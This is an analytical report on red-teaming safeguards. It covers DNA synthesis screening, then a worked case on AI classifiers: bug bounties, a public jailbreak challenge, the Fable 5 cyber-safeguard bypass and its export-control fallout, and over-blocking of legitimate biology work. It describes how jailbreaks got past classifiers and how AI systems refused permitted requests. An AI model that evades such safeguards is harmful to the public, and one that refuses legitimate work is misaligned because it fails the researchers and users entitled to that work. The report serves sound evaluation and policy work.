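Testers can also use harmless stand-ins. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter wanted to show how easily people could buy pieces of the smallpox virus's genome, and consulted scientists about choosing one that posed as little hazard as possible. NIST's use of safe proteins follows the same principle. But a stand-in has to look dangerous to the safeguard, because a company that ships a harmless-looking sequence has done nothing wrong. If the testers need only the company's decision, they may be able to cancel the order after approval, before anyone makes the DNA, though some companies might have caught the problem later.

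Khan and Thorat recommend stand-ins, simulated environments and formal legal and ethical review. They acknowledge that a very cautious test may miss serious weaknesses, while a more realistic one may cause legal and ethical disputes that set the field back. It makes sense to begin with software, where a failure produces no physical material, and to place real orders only for questions that software tests can't answer, such as how staff respond to a suspicious customer.

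The Paraphrase researchers gave their sensitive data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation that reviews requests and releases them only to people with a good reason to see them. Other scientists can then check the work without the data being public. This works only if IBBIS has the money and expertise to keep judging requests for many years.

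NIST's monthly test also uses intermediaries. IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA give the test sequences to companies, and NIST receives the results with the companies' names removed. Companies may be more willing to take part if poor results won't become public, but customers can't use anonymous results to choose a supplier.

### Whether to publish the results

One argument for publishing is that a company that loses nothing by screening badly may not improve, and a government may not act on a problem it hasn't heard about. The *Guardian*'s story led to calls for regulation, and Epstein and colleagues think that DNA companies probably took it as a warning. Publication also lets outsiders criticize a test. People could argue about MIT's methods because the researchers had made their conclusion public, but only a small circle can argue about EBRC's.

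But a detailed report could guide an attacker to a weakness before anyone has repaired it. This risk is greater for DNA screening than for most software, because the testers can't make 200 companies in many countries install a fix. Naming the companies that failed would also remove the uncertainty that IFP's argument relies on. Some researchers therefore publish selectively. Khan and Thorat describe a group that evaluated a widely used sequence-matching program and reported how often it raised false alarms, but withheld the cases in which the program missed something dangerous.

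A report could give the number of companies tested, the definition of a failure, the overall failure rate and how many companies followed up, while leaving out the companies' names, the sequences and the methods. A very high failure rate could still encourage some attackers, but the MIT figure is already public, so a newer one would probably add little danger. An independent reviewer could check the summary against the full data.

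In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio set a target for 2030 that 90% of companies should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic red-team tests. The public won't be able to tell whether the industry has met it unless somebody publishes an overall rate.

The new US policy makes secrecy harder to maintain. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, since federally funded buyers need to know which ones they may use. IFP had warned five months earlier that attackers could also use a public list of companies that screen to see which ones to avoid. A company that isn't on the list may still screen, so attackers can't be certain which companies don't. A law requiring every supplier in the country to screen would largely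 remove the conflict between informing buyers and keeping that information from attackers, because the government would no longer need to publish a list.

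## Worked case: safeguards against misuse of AI models

AI developers face a problem similar to that of DNA companies. Most people who ask a chatbot about viruses, toxins or software flaws have good reasons, but a few want to hurt somebody, and the two groups' questions can look the same. Developers therefore put several safeguards between a model and its users. Anthropic has published results from several rounds of attacks on one of its safeguards, so outsiders can see how well each result held up when the next one came in.

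### The layers

Developers start by training the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but this isn't enough to stop people who are determined to get round it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which a Claude model with no other protection blocked only 14% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts.

Developers then add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and step in if an exchange looks dangerous. To build them, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules for which content is acceptable. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A Claude model writes large numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sample requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. With the classifiers switched on, the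 success rate of the 10,000 prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 still worked, but Anthropic's human testers looked for universal jailbreaks, because these are much more useful to an attacker than a prompt that unlocks one answer.

Account checks let a developer apply different safeguards to different users. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strict classifiers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request about cyberattacks or biology, it passes the request to a weaker Claude model and tells the user.

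Developers monitor traffic to find attacks that no single exchange reveals. In the launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. But a developer can't treat every flagged request as an attack. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a classifier flags 50 in 100,000. At most one of those 50 is harmful, so a developer that banned everyone it flagged would ban at least 49 innocent users for each attacker.

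### A clean bounty, then a public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the classifiers through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they report. It then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it.

| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active participants | 339 participants |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
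| Target | A prototype that refused too many harmless questions | Apparently a later version that refused fewer |
| Task | Detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one technique | The same for eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Prize | Up to $15,000 | None at first, then $10,000 and $20,000 from the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

In the first five days of the public challenge, no participant got the model to give detailed answers to all eight questions. On the sixth and seventh days, four did, though Anthropic decided that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

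The second result is consistent with the first. If each of the 183 people in the bounty counts as one trial, their failure to find a universal jailbreak puts the chance that a similar person would succeed with similar effort below about 1.6%. One success among 339 people is 0.3%, well within that limit. If everyone in the bounty had had a one in 339 chance, there would still have been a 58% chance that all 183 failed. The bounty was good evidence that few people could find a universal jailbreak in the time they had (about 16 hours each, on average), but not that nobody could. Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak.

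Even the 0.3% is uncertain. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, the same as the total number of participants, so that total may leave out people who tried but didn't pass any questions.

The change of target also matters, because a filter that refuses nearly everything will survive almost any red team. Anthropic considered the prototype too strict and too expensive to be practical, and that strictness may account for part of the prototype's clean result. No one can tell how much the prizes helped, because all the successes in the challenge came after Anthropic announced the prizes, when participants had also had more time.

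Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally have repaired them. The grader made mistakes and refused to mark about 1% of submissions. Anthropic sensibly regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

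Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later attributes one universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, but according to the 2025 account, that jailbreak came from the public challenge and the bounty produced none. Developers' summaries of old tests are therefore worth checking against the original reports.

### How the successor has fared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system after its testers found more weaknesses. A detector that uses very little compute now monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange. If it flags something suspicious, a stronger classifier checks the question and answer together.

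The researchers paid people to attack each version, again with eight questions. They called a failure high-risk if a single technique got answers to more than five of the eight, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts | Techniques that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
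| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None |

The final version had the lowest failure rate, but a rate based on one failure is very uncertain. If the final version were as weak as the first generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the version before it, they would produce one or none about half the time. Even these figures overstate the evidence that the final version is stronger, because they treat every attempt as an independent trial when most were part of a longer campaign. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk failure took 30 hours to find.

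The paper reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but this depends on the definition. A footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and a technique that answers at least six of the eight seems to qualify. The results count only techniques that answer all eight. Both standards are reasonable, but a buyer who reads "no universal jailbreak" should know that the testers did find a technique that worked on most of the questions.

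According to another footnote, no one in the bounty for the version with two classifiers in sequence found a technique that got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This was the second time a version of this safeguard had passed one group's test and a different group had found flaws the first had missed. In February 2026, UK AISI reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

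The successor clearly needs less computing, at 3.5% of what the first generation used. Anthropic also says that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the researchers measured the first-generation system for comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the fall about a third.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Participants in a bounty programme had spent over 1,000 hours testing its cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The outside organisations that Anthropic engaged hadn't found one either, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic had again changed its definition of a universal jailbreak, this time to one that let a user work with the model as if its safeguards weren't there.

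Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past the safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited national security, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Its worry is easy to understand, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. Officials had a report that those safeguards had failed within three days of release, and the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a failure was. If the hole had been large,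 waiting for a full assessment could have given foreign attackers weeks of access.

After studying the report, Anthropic replied that the hole was real but minor. It found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic therefore classed the hole as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks only the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a safety margin.

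Katie Moussouris went further. She founded the security company Luta Security, helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic had privately shown her the report and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that what the researchers did was "not a guardrail bypass" because the model was doing ordinary defensive work. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She thought no developer could remove this ability without making the model less useful to them, and that foreign models outside US controls would soon match it anyway. She and others signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

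Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block the behaviour, and a technique got the model to do it anyway, so the technique is a jailbreak in the sense used here. Moussouris's argument is strongest on the separate question of whether the classifiers should have blocked the behaviour at all. She and Anthropic agree on severity. A jailbreak scores low for capability gain on Anthropic's draft scale if widely available tools can do the same, though Anthropic published that scale after the dispute began and had an obvious interest in a low score.

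The comparison with weaker models is good evidence only about the report's examples. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or had been planted. If weaker models could find those flaws, the examples couldn't show whether the technique would also unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Testing that would require trying the technique on tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its announcement doesn't describe a test of this kind.

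I think the report justified an urgent investigation, but the evidence that later became public doesn't justify taking the model away from everyone for nearly three weeks. The officials who made the decision on 12 June didn't have Anthropic's comparison with other models, but somebody could have run a rough version in a few days, since it only required giving the same tasks to models already on sale.

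The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

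### What "over 99%" establishes

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is useful evidence that the repair works against that technique, but its strength depends on the number of cases tested, which isn't in Anthropic's announcement. If the technique got through once in 200 attempts, the classifier blocked 99.5% of them, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.4%. By the rule of three, even with no failures, Anthropic would need about 300 attempts to support the claim.

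A low failure rate per attempt may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers can try again. Monitoring might catch a user who keeps setting off the classifier, though. Anthropic adds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is true, it matters more than the failure rate.

The figure is almost no evidence about other techniques, because Anthropic trained the classifier to stop one behaviour and then measured how well it stopped that behaviour. The classifier may also block related attacks, since it targets the behaviour and not just the wording of the reported requests, but showing this would require variants written by people who hadn't seen its training data. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That opinion is more independent than Anthropic's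 own percentage, but it is reported by Anthropic and comes with no numbers.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Moussouris had correctly predicted that blocking the behaviour would get in defenders' way, despite being wrong that it couldn't be blocked. In July, Moussouris published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

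Two months later, in September, Anthropic moved towards her position. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, says that users may now use the model to search for software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. The new rules therefore allowed much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. A failure can disappear because the owner repairs the safeguard or changes the rules, so a report that compares two versions should say which happened.

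### The price of strictness

The drawback of overly strict safeguards is even clearer in biology. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and such work is hard to separate from medicine. Researchers who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic decided to release Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because building a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

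*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the classifier, some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and the over-blocking became a running joke. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic rewrote the rules in August with advice from experts, retrained the classifier and cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. The change mostly helped students, healthcare workers and people with everyday medical questions. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic has since opened a programme that gives vetted life scientists a less restricted model.

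In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in all biology requests that the classifier diverted to a weaker model. In September, it described the 85% as the fall in diversions of harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the August figure could include some dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, but neither announcement gives a rate.

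Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more lenient. Suppose the old version blocked 1,000 harmless questions and 99 of 100 dangerous ones. A new version that blocks 150 harmless questions and 98 dangerous ones is a great improvement. If it blocks 150 harmless questions but only 60 dangerous ones, it has the same 85% reduction in harmless questions blocked, but most biosecurity experts would want it withdrawn. Anyone commissioning a filter test should ask for both error rates, measured on the same version. A test that finds no holes is also much more impressive if the filter lets ordinary users do their work.

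### Who gets to test

Nearly all these results come from Anthropic, which built the safeguards, set the questions, paid the testers and decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. It has been fairly open about its failures, and reported within days that its safeguards had been beaten in the public challenge. But it also chose the measure of success, and changed it from test to test. The Fable 5.1 announcement no longer mentions universal jailbreaks. It says that Anthropic, two outside organisations and an automated test by Gray Swan found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, so a jailbreak has to be more serious to count as a failure.

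The testing of Fable 5 gives a practical reason to involve testers whom the developer doesn't pay. The bounty and the other outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak, but UK AISI got part of the way to one in a short time. The institute doesn't rely on Anthropic for its next job, as a contractor would, though it still needs Anthropic to grant access, because submitting a model is voluntary.

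On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without first letting the UK AI Security Institute test it. The *Financial Times* reported that similar US organisations did get access (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The British government said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

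Anthropic gave no public reason at the time. A possible reason emerged later that month, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request concerned models released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so it may not explain the earlier decision. The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with Jones's report that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model in early September. The institute later tested another Claude model before its release.

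A government can be independent of a developer and still have its own interests. US officials may want to know what a model can do before other countries find out, and they may want US companies to stay ahead. Testers from a second government are useful, as a second red team is, because they are likely to look in different places and have less reason to keep quiet about what they find.

### What the law requires

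The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. But the Act lets developers use their own staff for the testing, so a company can comply without letting any outsider attack its model.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law that takes a different approach. It is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits won't necessarily include red-teaming. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its published safety framework could approve a company whose filter has a serious hole. How much the audits reveal about safeguards will depend on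 whether auditors have to attack them, or at least examine the full results of someone else's attacks.
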